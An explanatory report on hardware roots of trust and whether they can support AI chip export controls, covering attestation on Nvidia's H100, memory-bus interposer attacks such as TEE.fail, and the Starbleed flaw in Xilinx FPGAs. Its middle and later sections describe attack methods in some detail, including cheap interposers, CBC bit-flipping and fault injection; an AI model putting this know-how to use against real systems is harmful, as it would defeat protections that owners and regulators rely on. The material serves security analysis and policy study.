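# Hardware roots of trust and whether they can be kept uncompromised in AI chip governance

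## What a root of trust is, and what AI chip controls need from it

A hardware root of trust is the part of a chip that every other security check relies on and that nothing else checks. It usually consists of a small program fixed in the silicon and a few cryptographic keys. A device can use these to refuse software that its maker did not approve, and to give an outsider evidence of which device it is and what code it has loaded. Phones, servers and game consoles have had roots of trust for years. Several proposals for governing artificial intelligence would rely on those in AI accelerators, such as Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, which companies use to train and run large AI models.

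Suppose a firm exports a few thousand AI chips to a data centre abroad, on condition that they stay there. Every month each chip reports its serial number, its location and the version of its firmware (the low-level code that runs on the chip's own processors), and signs the report with a key stored inside it. A regulator on another continent receives the reports, and the signatures are valid. She has to decide whether to believe the reports, though she has never seen the data centre and the owner, who might profit from moving the chips, has had physical possession of them for a year.

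The alternative to a signed message from a chip is mostly its owner's word. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom all relied on developers' self-reported figures in trying to track large AI training runs. None had an independent technical way to check them. A signed message would be better evidence, provided that the part of the chip that signed it still works as designed.

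### The trusted computing base

Much of the vocabulary for this problem comes from the US Air Force, which in the early 1970s wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reports a panel's work on how to make that safe. Until then the Air Force had protected a computer by putting a barrier around it and requiring the same clearance of everyone inside. The panel worried about a "malicious user" who has a legitimate account and writes programs to take over the operating system.

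A reference monitor is a mechanism that stands between programs and everything they might use, and checks each request against a list of what that user may do. Anderson set three conditions for it. The mechanism must always be invoked, because any program that can skip the check becomes part of the security apparatus. It must be tamperproof, which in the second volume of the *Planning Study* (1972) covers alteration by hand as well as by program. And it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, since otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly and that nothing bypasses it.

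Anderson applied the conditions to a Honeywell computer of the time and its operating system, GCOS III. The hardware confined each user's program to its own stretch of memory, but this confinement did not apply when the operating system acted on the user's behalf, so the check did not always run. If the operating system itself was considered the reference monitor, then the monitor had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify.

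The whole set of things that have to work became known a little later as the trusted computing base. *Specification of a Trusted Computing Base (TCB)* (Nibaldi, 1979) defined it as all of an operating system's access control mechanisms, including hardware, firmware and microcode (the lowest layer of instructions inside a processor). The concept is attractive because if designers can prove that this one part enforces the rules, the rest of the system can do no harm.

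In practice, the trusted part of a system tends to grow. *Design and Verification of Secure Systems* (Rushby, 1981) gives the example of a print spooler, the program that queues documents for a shared printer. The spooler has to read files at every level of secrecy and delete them afterwards. The security rules forbid this, so designers exempt it from them. Every exempt program must then also be verified. When the US Defense Department drew up criteria for rating computer products in the 1980s, it accepted that many products would have a trusted computing base too big to analyze completely, and it put them in the lower classes.

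*Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) defines the trusted computing base as the small amount of hardware and software that security depends on, as distinct from the much larger amount that can misbehave without affecting security. A digitally signed message can pass through any number of insecure disks and networks and still be equally good evidence of who signed it. The regulator therefore has to trust whatever produced the signature, but not the data centre's servers or staff that carry the message.

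A component is trusted if its failure would break the security policy, whether or not anyone has grounds to expect it to work. It is trustworthy only if such grounds exist. People easily confuse the two, often by arguing that a component is trustworthy because nobody has broken it yet. Anderson reported that every known team that had tried to break into the computers of the time had succeeded, and added that even if a team had failed, the security of the system would have remained unknown.

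### From boot ROM to signed statement

A root of trust is the innermost part of the trusted computing base, and trust in the other parts derives from it in sequence. Designs differ, and Nvidia has its own, but the usual order of events is roughly as follows.

When the power comes on, the processor takes its first instructions from the boot ROM, a read-only memory whose contents the factory built into the circuit. The chip also has fuses, tiny switches that the factory can set once and never reset. Some of them hold the maker's public key, or a fingerprint of it, and others typically hold a secret unique to that chip. In a process called secure boot, the boot ROM fetches the next piece of code from ordinary, rewritable memory and computes its hash, a short number that changes if any bit of the code changes. It then uses the maker's public key to check that the maker signed that hash. If the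 signature is wrong, the chip stops. Otherwise, the new code runs and checks the next piece in the same way.

Secure boot keeps unapproved code out but gives an outsider nothing to look at. For that, many chips also record what they load. Before each stage runs, the chip adds the stage's hash, which engineers call a measurement, to a protected register that software can extend but cannot overwrite:

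R_new = H(R_old ‖ H(code))

Here H is the hash function and ‖ joins two values end to end. Each value depends on all the earlier ones, so changing any stage, or the order of the stages, changes the final value. Malicious code that loads late cannot set the register back to the value that a clean start would have produced.

The remaining step is attestation, a signed statement by the device about its identity and the code it runs. The regulator, acting as verifier, sends the chip a random number it has never used before. The chip signs this number, the register's value and its own identity together with a private key. It attaches a certificate in which the maker vouches that the key belongs to a genuine chip. The regulator checks the certificate and the signature, then confirms that the response contains the random number it sent, which rules out a replay of an earlier response. Finally, it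 compares the register's value with the one the maker publishes for approved firmware.

Strictly, she now knows one thing: something that holds the private key signed these values after she chose her number. Lampson and colleagues have a useful phrase for the gap between this and what she wants to know. A key "speaks for" a machine if we may treat whatever the key signs as coming from the machine. Their theory works out what follows from such relations, but it cannot establish the starting facts, and in their own system they simply assumed that the encryption, the hardware and the local operating system on each computer were sound. The regulator's starting facts look something like this:

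- The private key exists in that chip and nowhere else.
- The circuit matches its design, and the code that took the measurements recorded what really loaded.
- The maker kept its own signing keys safe, and certified only real chips.
- The approved firmware has no flaw that an attacker can exploit once it is running. A measurement identifies code as it loads. It is no evidence that the code is any good, or that nobody altered it in memory an hour later.

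A boot ROM meets Anderson's conditions better than most things in computing. It runs at every start, software cannot rewrite it, and it is far smaller than an operating system. But the maker cannot rewrite it either, so any mistake in it is permanent in chips already in the field.

### Where the checking stops

To test one of these assumptions, the regulator needs instruments that contain software and chips, which she must also trust. Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, gave the classic account of this problem in his 1984 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. He asked how far one should trust a statement that a program is free of hidden malicious code, and suggested that it may matter more to trust the people who wrote the program.

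Thompson's demonstration used a compiler, the program that turns readable source code into machine instructions. The attacker alters the compiler so that it plants a back door whenever it compiles the program that handles logins. Anyone who read the compiler's source would notice this, so the attacker also makes the compiler recognise its own source and put both changes back whenever somebody compiles a new version of it. The attacker can then restore the clean source. The login program stays compromised, and, as *Reflections on Trusting Trust* puts it, there is "no trace in source anywhere". Thompson remarked that he could as well have picked hardware microcode. He also said that such bugs get harder to detect as the level of the program gets lower, and a root of trust is at about the lowest level.

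Programmers can partly address this by rebuilding the suspect compiler from its source with a second compiler of independent origin and comparing the results. The check works only if the second compiler does not carry the same alteration, so programmers have to trust that compiler instead. This still helps, because an attacker now has to corrupt two unrelated compilers. Regulators have no comparably easy check for chips, because they cannot have an accelerator made again in a rival factory and compare the two bit by bit.

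Choosing a root of trust means deciding where checking will stop. That decision can be reasonable if there is evidence to support it, but the evidence has to come from something other than the chip's reports about itself, such as an independent review of the design or laboratory dissection of randomly selected chips.

### Attacks on a chip in the hand

An attacker who physically holds a chip can often recover its secrets without breaking its cryptography, by measuring its power use, its timing, or the radiation or light it emits. This is called a side-channel attack. For example, a processor draws slightly different current depending on the bits it handles, so an attacker with enough recordings of that current can use statistics to work out a key that never appears in any output.

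In fault injection, an attacker causes an error in the chip at a useful moment, for example by disturbing its supply voltage. An error during the signature check in secure boot may let the chip run code it should have rejected. The attacker doesn't need to break the signature scheme, because the error disrupts the step that acts on its result.

In invasive probing, the attacker opens the chip's package and reads or changes the circuit directly. This takes a well-equipped laboratory, and the attacker will probably ruin some chips in the process.

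The two main kinds of defence against physical attack are tamper evidence and tamper response. A tamper-evident device keeps a trace of interference, which helps only if an inspector examines the device and knows what to look for. A tamper-responding device detects interference and erases its keys or disables itself. It needs no inspector, but its sensors usually need constant power, and a false alarm can permanently disable a very expensive accelerator.

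Policy papers also use the term "tamper-proof" for chips. This is best read as an aim, since failed attacks cannot prove that the next one will also fail. Ansari argues that governance should not wait for tamper-proof chips, and that the right standard is tamper evidence, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors verify nuclear commitments. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, likewise accepts that tamper evidence could be enough where occasional physical inspection is possible. Because inspection depends on physical access, this argument is persuasive for a treaty partner that has agreed to admit inspectors, but much less so for smuggled chips in an undeclared building.

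An attack does much more damage if it is a class break, meaning that once somebody finds it, it works on every device of that type at little extra cost. If an attack costs F to develop and c to apply to each chip, the average cost over n chips is F/n + c. To use invented figures, an attack that costs $2 million to develop and $50 per chip to apply averages $250 a chip across 10,000 accelerators, which a smuggler would likely pay. An attack that needs $100,000 of laboratory time per chip would cost more than most accelerators are worth.

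Designers can influence whether an attack compromises one chip or all of them. If the maker puts the same secret in every chip, an attacker who extracts it from one in a laboratory has compromised them all. Giving each chip its own secret limits the damage to that chip's identity, and the attacker has to start again on the next. A mistake in the boot ROM is a class break however the maker assigns keys.

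### Three adversaries

CNAS sorts the settings in which controls must work into minimally, covertly and openly adversarial ones, and Ansari sorts attackers into commercial firms, well-resourced non-state groups and nation states. For a root of trust, sorting attackers by access is more useful, because a small company with physical access to the chip can do things that an intelligence service with only a network connection cannot.

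A remote intruder reaches the device over a network or by getting malicious software onto it. The owner and the maker both want to keep the intruder out, so they cooperate. The owner locks the room and installs the updates.

An owner with physical possession of the device can take as much time as they like, buy spare units to destroy, and decline any update that would fix a vulnerability they are exploiting. They also control the power supply, the cooling and every wire that leads to the chip.

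Finally, a state or a manufacturer may be able to alter the device before delivery, by changing the design, the factory process, the firmware or the package in transit. A malicious change to the circuit itself is called a hardware Trojan. The chip's own checks are of little use against a Trojan because they run on the altered hardware.

Most commercial security is designed to stop remote attackers, with exceptions such as game consoles and the modules banks use to guard keys. AI chip controls often have to treat the chip's owner as an adversary. In CNAS's usage, this can be an ordinary company that wants to avoid a regulation. CNAS acknowledges that commercial versions of the features it wants to build on do not typically stop a well-resourced attacker with physical access. In January 2024, it estimated that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to provide adequate hardware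 security.

The older theory does not fill this gap. Anderson's study considered a malicious user who attacks through programs. It required the reference monitor to resist alteration by hand, but assumed physical security and working hardware. Nibaldi left physical measures out of scope, and Lampson and colleagues assumed sound hardware on every machine. These assumptions were sensible for a computer inside an Air Force building, where guards controlled physical access, but the only guards around an exported accelerator work for its owner.

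The parties will also disagree about who the adversary is that might compromise a chip before delivery. An American export official sees an American chip designer as an ally, but a foreign buyer or the other side of a treaty sees that designer and its government as the people best placed to hide something in the chip. Anderson described a domestic version of this problem, writing that nobody could certify that software maintained by the manufacturer contained no trap doors. He wanted security-critical parts to come from fully cleared people in a secure environment, but two rival states have no pool of people whom both would clear.

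### Four claims

AI chip controls need different things from a root of trust, so asking only whether it can be compromised doesn't settle much. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) reviewed proposals for hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are security features in or around an accelerator that report on or limit its location or use. They want these mechanisms to withstand well-resourced attackers, potentially including states. The proposals rest on four claims, about a chip's identity, location, workload and permission to run, and each can fail differently.

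Identity is the claim that a particular, genuine chip is responding. It fails if anything else can sign as that chip, because someone has extracted the key or obtained a false certificate from the maker. The owner could then answer the regulator from a laptop while the accelerator is in another country or no longer exists. Identity comes closest to what a root of trust provides by itself, and the other claims generally depend on it.

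Location is the claim that the chip is where its owner declared it to be. A chip's position has to be calculated from outside signals, such as satellite broadcasts or the travel time of messages, and the owner may control the signals that reach it. A location claim can therefore be false even when the root of trust works correctly, because the chip can sign a position derived from false inputs. For location, "compromised" has to mean that the chip is not at the declared location and the check still passes, whatever the cause.

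A workload claim is about what the chip has been computing, for instance how much calculation went into training a model, on which data, and with how many other chips in the cluster. It needs by far the largest trusted computing base, which includes the firmware that counts operations, the counters themselves, and the links between chips. Ansari notes that Nvidia's H100 accelerator already has counters for operations and data traffic, but that Nvidia built them for debugging and that firmware can access them, so they are weak evidence against a hostile owner. A workload claim fails if the signed record differs from what the chip did. Even when all the records are true, the regulator can reach a wrong conclusion if part of the training ran on chips that never reported.

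For permission to run, the chip checks evidence instead of supplying it. The regulator or the maker signs a licence, and the chip refuses to work without a valid one. The claim fails if the chip runs without a valid licence, whether because someone forged one, made an expired one look current, or disabled the check. The risk that someone disables the check makes permission harder to protect than the other three claims in one respect. An owner can get round a licence just by making the chip start without one, which fault injection is well suited to, whereas deceiving a regulator about identity requires a signature that the regulator will accept.

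Licences can also stop a lawful owner's chips from working. Lampson and colleagues call a system "fail-secure" if a fault in an untrusted part can make it wrongly deny access but never wrongly grant it. A licensed accelerator built on this principle stops when no renewal arrives, even if the cause is a broken network cable. If licences last a month, a smuggled chip can keep working for up to a month after the regulator withdraws permission, but if they last a day, every lawful data centre has to reach the licensor daily or shut down. Lampson and colleagues faced the same trade-off in deciding how long a computer should rely on a credential before fetching a fresh one, and found no setting that avoids it.

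## The root of trust in Nvidia's data-centre chips

Nvidia's recent data-centre accelerators can already sign statements about their identity and firmware. Nvidia says that it has authenticated GPU firmware since the Volta V100, and that the Turing and Ampere generations added encrypted firmware, firmware revocation, and countermeasures against fault injection. The Hopper generation, which includes the H100, introduced an on-chip root of trust and a start-up sequence that records what it loads. Its successor, Blackwell, also has both features.

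Nvidia's *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes* list the firmware versions needed to use these features on the H100, H200, H800 and H20. Nvidia made the H800 and H20 for the Chinese market under US export rules, so some of the chips that export officials worry about also have these features.

Nvidia sells its root of trust and related features under the name confidential computing, which lets a customer rent a machine in someone else's data centre without letting the operator read the customer's data. It did not build them for regulators. The customer's program runs in a confidential virtual machine, a simulated computer whose memory the server's main processor encrypts. Neither the operator's staff nor the hypervisor, the program that divides a server among customers, can read that memory. Intel's version is called TDX and AMD's is called SEV-SNP, and the general term is trusted execution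 environment. A GPU can extend such an environment but needs a host processor that can create one.

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest independent account of the GPU's part. The team, from IBM Research and Ohio State University, studied the H100. Nvidia publishes only high-level descriptions, so they reconstructed the design by intercepting messages between Nvidia's software and the chip. They compared the results with Nvidia's patents, a conference talk and a forum post by one of its engineers.

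### The processors behind the signature

An H100 has several small control processors besides the circuits that do AI arithmetic. The Foundation Security Processor starts first, from its own boot ROM. Some boards also carry a separate security controller, made by Microchip, which checks the same firmware again. The Foundation Security Processor then checks Nvidia's signature on the firmware of the GPU System Processor, which manages the GPU and agrees encryption keys with the driver, the host software that operates the GPU. By Gu and colleagues' reading, only another processor, SEC2, can reach the Device Identity Key, a private key unique to each GPU that the factory burns into the fuses.

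It is unclear which processor handles attestation. Nvidia named the Foundation Security Processor in its talk but SEC2 in its patents, and outsiders cannot observe how the processors hand over to one another inside the chip. Gu and colleagues point out that the answer makes no difference to a customer, who has to trust both. It would matter to an evaluator who had to certify the code that handles the key. Mistakes at this level can also be permanent, as Nvidia found with the boot ROM of the Tegra processor used in the Nintendo Switch.

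Checking signatures would not by itself stop an owner from installing an old version with a known flaw, because Nvidia signed that version too. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, a company white paper (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), lists software rollback among the attacks the design should withstand. According to Nvidia's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix*, a Hopper system using these features has no supported way to return from firmware 1.8.0 or later to 1.7.1 or earlier. Such a barrier takes effect only once the owner installs the newer version. If the owner declines the update, the verifier has to check the version number in the chip's report and reject the old version.

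The protections also depend on a setting called confidential mode, in which the GPU blocks most access from the host, disables its debugging port and encrypts the data it exchanges with the host. A small memory chip attached to the GPU stores the setting. Whoever administers the host can change it, and the change takes effect at the next reset.

### One attestation, from request to result

Suppose a customer rents a confidential virtual machine with an H100 attached. A program inside the virtual machine, called the verifier, must confirm that the GPU is genuine and in an approved state before the virtual machine sends it any data.

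The verifier first collects a chain of five certificates, in this order: Nvidia's root certificate, one for the GPU model, one for the authority that provisions GPUs, one for this GPU's identity, and one for its attestation key. The last two come from the GPU and the others from the driver. A corrupted driver could supply a false root, so the verifier replaces the driver's root certificate with its own copy. It then checks the signatures and queries an Nvidia server to find out whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.

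Next, the verifier sends a fresh random number and asks for a report. The GPU signs the report with its attestation key, which it derives from a secret in its fuses and from measurements of its firmware:

AK = f(S, M)

Here AK is the attestation key, S the fused secret, M the measurements and f a key-derivation function. Firmware with a different measurement produces a different key, so altered firmware can't sign with the approved version's key. The Device Identity Key signs the certificate for the attestation key, which ties the report to one physical GPU.

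The report contains 64 measurement records, with hashes of components such as firmware and configuration settings, and identifies the firmware and driver versions. The verifier downloads Nvidia's reference files for those versions, checks their signatures, and compares each record with the allowed values in the files. Verification fails if any record doesn't match. If everything matches, the customer can switch the GPU to its ready state and start work.

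A customer who is not in the building also needs evidence about the virtual machine, since the verifier runs inside it. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system in which the remote party checks two documents together. One is the GPU's report. The other is a "quote", the host processor's signed statement about what the virtual machine loaded. A regulator asking about an exported accelerator would be in much the same position as this customer, and would have to trust the following:

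- Nvidia's signing keys and online services. They determine which firmware the GPU accepts, which GPUs count as genuine, which certificates are still valid and which measurements are acceptable. Anyone who controlled all of them could make a dishonest GPU pass.
- The GPU's boot ROM, fuses and control processors, with the firmware that runs on them.
- The host processor's trusted execution environment, which has its own root of trust, firmware and certificates from Intel or AMD.
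- The software inside the virtual machine, including the operating system, Nvidia's drivers and the verifier.

Anderson wanted the trusted part of a system to be small enough to analyse completely. In Nvidia's system, that part is large, and outsiders cannot read much of it. Nvidia has published the source code of its attestation tools and of its kernel driver modules, which run inside the operating system. It keeps the code of the GPU's control processors closed, along with much of CUDA, the software through which customers' programs use the GPU. It also publishes no general description of the GPU's control registers, which software uses to configure the chip.

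The GPU's report identifies firmware and configuration, but not which model the GPU trained or how long the training took. Hardware performance counters could supply some of that information, but full confidential mode switches them off. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that somebody could use the counters to infer what the GPU is doing, but a regulator checking a workload claim would want to make the same inference.

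### Flaws that outsiders have found

Gu and colleagues tested how well confidential mode holds up against a hostile host. One of their programs read about 4.2 million positions in the GPU's register space. With confidential mode on, 99.78 per cent returned zero, but 1,042 positions returned other values. The operator needs some of these positions to manage the GPU. Without documentation, the researchers could not tell whether all of them were harmless, and they called on Nvidia to explain what they are for.

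They found clearer gaps in the traffic between the virtual machine and the GPU, which passes through memory that the host can read and change. The driver encrypts the contents of its management commands but leaves much of the bookkeeping data around them exposed. A hostile host could alter some of that data so that commands run out of order, twice or not at all. It could also tamper with the signals that show when the GPU has finished erasing memory. The researchers could not determine whether customers' own computations have similar gaps, because the CUDA software that handles them is closed-source.

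The researchers did not obtain the fused key or find a way to forge a report. They disclosed all their findings to Nvidia and proposed fixes, such as encrypting the bookkeeping too. The gaps are in the software stack, so Nvidia can probably close most of them on chips already in use if the owners install the updates.

Other researchers have attacked Nvidia GPUs through Rowhammer, a weakness in memory chips where heavy use of one row of cells can flip bits in neighbouring rows. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) covers three such attacks. In one of them, bit flips in the GPU's memory gave the attacker control of all the host processor's memory. Two of the three work only when the IOMMU, a unit that limits which memory a device can reach, is off, which is the default. Turning it on blocks them. The third worked on Nvidia's RTX A6000 even with the IOMMU on,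 and gave the attacker administrator's rights.

The A6000 is a workstation card with a different type of memory from the H100's, so the result may not carry over to data-centre accelerators. The attacks also targeted control of the host rather than the GPU's keys. They matter for attestation because they change memory after the start-up measurements, while the machine is running.

A more direct threat to the signed reply comes from the host processor's own root of trust. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes an attack on AMD's EPYC Milan server processors that extracts the secret seed from which the processor derives its attestation keys. The attack combines a flaw in how AMD's security processor decrypts firmware with weak access controls on the fuses that hold the seed. It works through software alone, so a server's owner could attempt it without a laboratory. New firmware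 might block the attack, but it can't replace a seed that someone has already copied. Whoever holds the seed could presumably sign as a fully updated processor, whatever firmware the machine was running.

### The 2025 attacks on server memory

In 2025 researchers disclosed three physical attacks on trusted execution environments, called Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. In each, the attacker fits an interposer, a small circuit board, between a server's memory modules and their sockets. The processor encrypts what it writes to this memory, and the trusted execution environments relied on that encryption to keep secrets from anyone monitoring the connection between processor and memory.

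The equipment for the WireTap attack costs about $1,000 and that for Battering RAM under $50, according to Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test instruments. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) identifies third-generation Xeon servers, which use the older DDR4 memory, as the Intel hardware exposed to these attacks. Between them, the two attacks broke AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's SGX, which protects single programs rather than whole virtual machines, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *Intel and AMD Trusted Enclaves, a Foundation For Network Security, Fall To Physical Attacks*.

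Newer servers use DDR5 memory, which is faster and harder to observe. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) still observed it for under $1,000, using second-hand equipment and simple soldering tools. An earlier estimate had put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000. The attack defeated SGX and TDX on fifth-generation Xeon processors and SEV-SNP on AMD's Zen 5. Intel's notice also lists its fourth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors as affected.

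All three attacks exploit the same property of the encryption. In simplified form, the processor computes

C = E(K, a, P)

where P is the data, a the memory address, K the key and C the encrypted result. The same data at the same address always gives the same C until the key changes. Someone watching the connection can't decrypt C, but can see when a value repeats, and repetitions can leak enough to recover a secret.

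Nvidia avoided this weakness on the link between GPU and host by using a counter that changes the encrypted result every time. Nertney and Mandakolathur, who describe the counter, call it "unacceptable" for identical messages to look identical after encryption. Intel's earlier SGX for personal computers also varied its encryption with each write, but Intel gave up this defence against physical attack to make SGX usable on large servers. Chuang and colleagues explain the change as a way to protect up to 1 terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes.

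Chuang and colleagues extracted an attestation key from an Intel server whose official status was fully trusted and up to date. With this key, they could sign false statements on behalf of any number of other machines with almost no extra effort, at least until Intel identified and revoked the key. Once an attacker has such a key, a genuine report from an Nvidia GPU no longer proves that the GPU is attached to the machine presenting the report, or that the GPU's work is running in a protected environment.

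Chuang and colleagues also tried their methods on systems in commercial use. Some cryptocurrency networks let a stranger's server join from anywhere if it presents a valid attestation, which makes them a fairly close precedent for regulating chips in buildings that nobody inspects. One of these networks, Secret, was worth about $57 million, and its servers all held the same master key inside their protected environments. The researchers obtained that key by attacking a single server, which gave them access to the whole network's confidential data. They did not need the server's attestation key, so protecting attestation keys better would not have prevented the attack.

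SecurityWeek reported that Intel and AMD published advisories when the researchers disclosed TEE.fail. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no plans for a mitigation because it considers physical attacks out of scope for SEV-SNP. Intel also said the attack was out of scope, as it had for the two earlier attacks. It told the researchers that it cannot change the memory encryption of existing processors through a microcode update.

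These replies are consistent with the companies' earlier documents, which left physical security to whoever runs the data centre. Nvidia's white paper is harder to reconcile with the replies. The August 2025 version excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" but lists protection against basic ones as a goal, and specifies that interposers on DDR memory "cannot leak data or code". Nvidia relies on Intel and AMD to encrypt the host's memory, and both of them exclude the attack that Nvidia's goal covers. A hobbyist can carry out that attack for less than $1,000, so it is also hard to describe as sophisticated.

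The attacks did not recover the key fused into the GPU. An H100's own memory sits inside the chip's package, so there is no socket for an interposer. An attacker would have to open the package, which Gu and colleagues consider difficult and likely to destroy the chip. That is reassuring about the GPU's root of trust, but a determined owner with spare chips might try opening packages, which Nvidia's threat model does not cover.

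By September 2026 the memory problem still had no general fix. *TEE Anchor* (2026) concludes that a robust one needs changes to the processor's encryption hardware and that waiting for it is "not realistic as of 2026". It proposes that an organisation endorse its machines, in addition to the processor maker's attestation. Chuang and colleagues report that several cryptocurrency projects are starting to check that a server is in a secure cloud facility, or to use lists of individual processors known to be in safe places.

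These responses are sensible for a customer choosing among cloud companies, but they don't help much with AI chip controls. The regulator wanted to use the chip's signature as evidence of its location, but now she can't rely on the signature unless she already knows where the chip is. An endorsement from the data centre's operator is also close to the self-reporting that attestation was supposed to replace.

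### Protecting a customer and binding one

According to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), a trusted execution environment separates the roles of running the chip, securing it and controlling the data. When a hospital rents GPUs from a cloud provider, the provider runs the chips, companies such as Intel and Nvidia secure them, and the hospital controls the data. The hospital wants the attestation to be accurate. It chooses the software in the virtual machine, and if a check fails, it can refuse to send its data.

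A company that buys accelerators under an export condition often runs the data centre and chooses its software. Gu and colleagues treat the confidential virtual machine as a critical part of the trusted computing base because it has full privileges to configure the GPU. They warn that an attacker who takes it over undermines the GPU's protection. Under an export control, the party the regulator distrusts has this access from the first day. Encryption between the virtual machine and the GPU does not constrain an owner who legitimately controls the virtual machine's software.

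Confidential computing also does not guarantee that the service will stay available. Nvidia acknowledges in its white paper that a malicious operator can cut a customer's network connection or power. The customer would notice and could go elsewhere, but a regulator who stops receiving reports cannot tell whether the chip has been smuggled or a cable has broken. An owner who does not want to produce reports can also turn off confidential mode and keep training models on the accelerator. A customer would respond by withholding its data, but a regulator has no similar leverage unless the hardware needs a valid report to keep running.

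Nvidia has restricted GPU owners before, with a feature that keeps decoded films in a protected area of the GPU's memory so that viewers can't copy them. Nvidia's engineers started from that feature when they first considered confidential computing. A control on AI chips would have to withstand owners with much more money at stake than a film is worth. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists anti-tamper hardware, verification of chip location and enforcement of limits on computing use as unsolved problems. For the GPU's fused key to serve such a control, the GPU would have to respond to the regulator without relying on the host processor, and treat every program its owner runs as potentially hostile.

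## Xilinx: encrypted and authenticated configuration files

For about 25 years, makers of programmable chips have had to treat the person holding the chip as a possible attacker. A field-programmable gate array, or FPGA, is a chip whose circuits the customer configures after it leaves the factory. A company that builds a medical scanner around an FPGA puts its own design into the chip, then sells the scanner to people who may want to copy or change that design. FPGA makers added encryption around 2000 to prevent this, and researchers have published ways to break it since at least 2011. Most of these attacks are on chips from Xilinx, which had about half the FPGA market in 2020 and now belongs to AMD.

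### What the configuration file holds

Most of an FPGA is a grid called the fabric, which consists of small tables that can each compute any simple logical function, with switchable wiring between them. The bitstream is the file that fills in the tables and sets the switches. Most FPGAs lose their configuration when the power goes off, so the bitstream is stored in a separate memory chip on the circuit board, and the FPGA loads it at every start. A circuit called the configuration engine reads the file, carries out the commands in it and writes the rest into the fabric. Nobody can change this engine after manufacture, so it has much the same role as a boot ROM.

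Anyone who has the board can usually copy the bitstream, either by reading the memory chip or by recording the traffic when the device starts. In *The Unpatchable Silicon*, Ender, Moradi and Paar (2020) explain that an attacker who can read the file can clone the product or find cryptographic keys in the design, while one who can load their own file can add a hardware Trojan or even destroy the chip by configuring short circuits. Encryption is meant to keep attackers from reading the file, and authentication is meant to keep them from loading their own by verifying that the file came from the right source and has not been altered.

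AI chip controls depend mainly on authentication, which is meant to stop an accelerator's owner from replacing the firmware that counts the chip's operations. A regulator would lose little if the owner could only read that firmware.

Some data-centre accelerators are FPGAs, and their designers tend to assume that the manufacturer's protections work. *BOLT* (2025), a design for a data store that hides which entries its users look up, relies on the FPGA manufacturer for a tamper-resistant boot ROM, keys and decryption circuit. Xilinx's record is evidence of how safe that assumption has been.

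### How the 7-series protected its files

The 7-series generation of Xilinx chips brought in around 35 per cent of the company's revenue in 2018. It encrypts bitstreams with AES-256, a standard cipher with a 256-bit key. The product's manufacturer loads the key into fuses or a small battery-backed memory, and the chip has no command for reading it back. For authentication, the manufacturer appends an HMAC, a checksum that depends on a second secret key, to the file. The FPGA recomputes the HMAC from the decrypted data and resets itself if the two values differ.

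AES works on blocks of 128 bits, so a long file needs a rule for linking the blocks. The 7-series uses cipher block chaining, or CBC, in which the chip recovers each block like this:

P_i = D_K(C_i) XOR C_(i-1)

Here C_i is the i-th encrypted block, P_i is the same block decrypted, and D_K is AES decryption with the key K. XOR compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ.

An example with four-bit blocks shows the weakness. Suppose D_K(C_2) is 1011 and C_1 is 0110. The chip computes 1011 XOR 0110 and gets 1101, where a last bit of 1 keeps a debugging port locked. If an attacker changes the last bit of C_1, making it 0111, the chip computes 1011 XOR 0111 and gets 1100, which unlocks the port.

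The attacker didn't need to know K, only which bit controlled the port. This is often easy to find out, because Xilinx's software lays out the start of every file in the same way. Changing C_1 also makes block 1 decrypt to nonsense, but this may not matter if the block held nothing important.

This kind of encryption therefore hides a file's contents but doesn't stop people from making predictable changes to them. The HMAC was meant to detect such changes.

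### Starbleed

Starbleed, an attack by Ender, Moradi and Paar, worked because the configuration engine carried out each command as soon as it had decrypted it, but finished the HMAC check only at the end of the file. The check still correctly rejected the altered files, and the attack did not break AES.

Before the check failed, an altered command could make the engine copy 32 bits of the decrypted design into a register that anyone connected to the chip could read. The failed check made the chip reset itself and clear almost everything, but it kept the contents of this register because a feature for recovering from failed updates needs them after a reset. The attacker could repeat the process until they had the whole design.

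The second flaw was that Xilinx's format stored the HMAC key inside the encrypted file, and the chip did not check the key against anything stored elsewhere. An attacker who could get around the encryption could read the key or replace it. The researchers also found that they could use the chip's own decryption to construct validly encrypted files, so they could load any design and the chip would accept it as genuine. In the slides for their *Starbleed* talk, Ender, Moradi and Paar (2020) call the two errors "use before validate" and "key dependency".

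The attacker needs the encrypted file and a connection to one of two configuration ports, which engineers commonly leave accessible for debugging. Ender and colleagues used an inexpensive microcontroller board and recovered the design of a mid-sized chip in 3 hours and 42 minutes. They estimated that the largest chip they listed would take about 26 hours. They also argued that an attack over a network is possible where a connected microcontroller controls the port.

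The AES key never left the chip, so an attacker needs a working chip that holds the key. But many manufacturers are tempted to use one key for the whole product because that makes keys much simpler to manage, and an attacker with a single unit can then read and forge configuration files for every unit.

Starbleed affects all four 7-series families (Spartan, Artix, Kintex and Virtex). It also affects the older Virtex-6, but less completely, because the attacker cannot recover two of every 32 bits.

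### Why Xilinx could not repair it

The researchers told Xilinx about Starbleed on 24 September 2019. The company confirmed the flaw the next day and acknowledged that it could not be patched without changing the silicon. The flaw was in the circuit that reads the configuration files, and loading a new file cannot change that circuit. According to *Critical "StarBleed" Vulnerability in FPGA Chips Identified* (2020), from the Horst Görtz Institute for IT Security in Bochum, where two of the researchers worked, only replacing the chips would fix the flaw.

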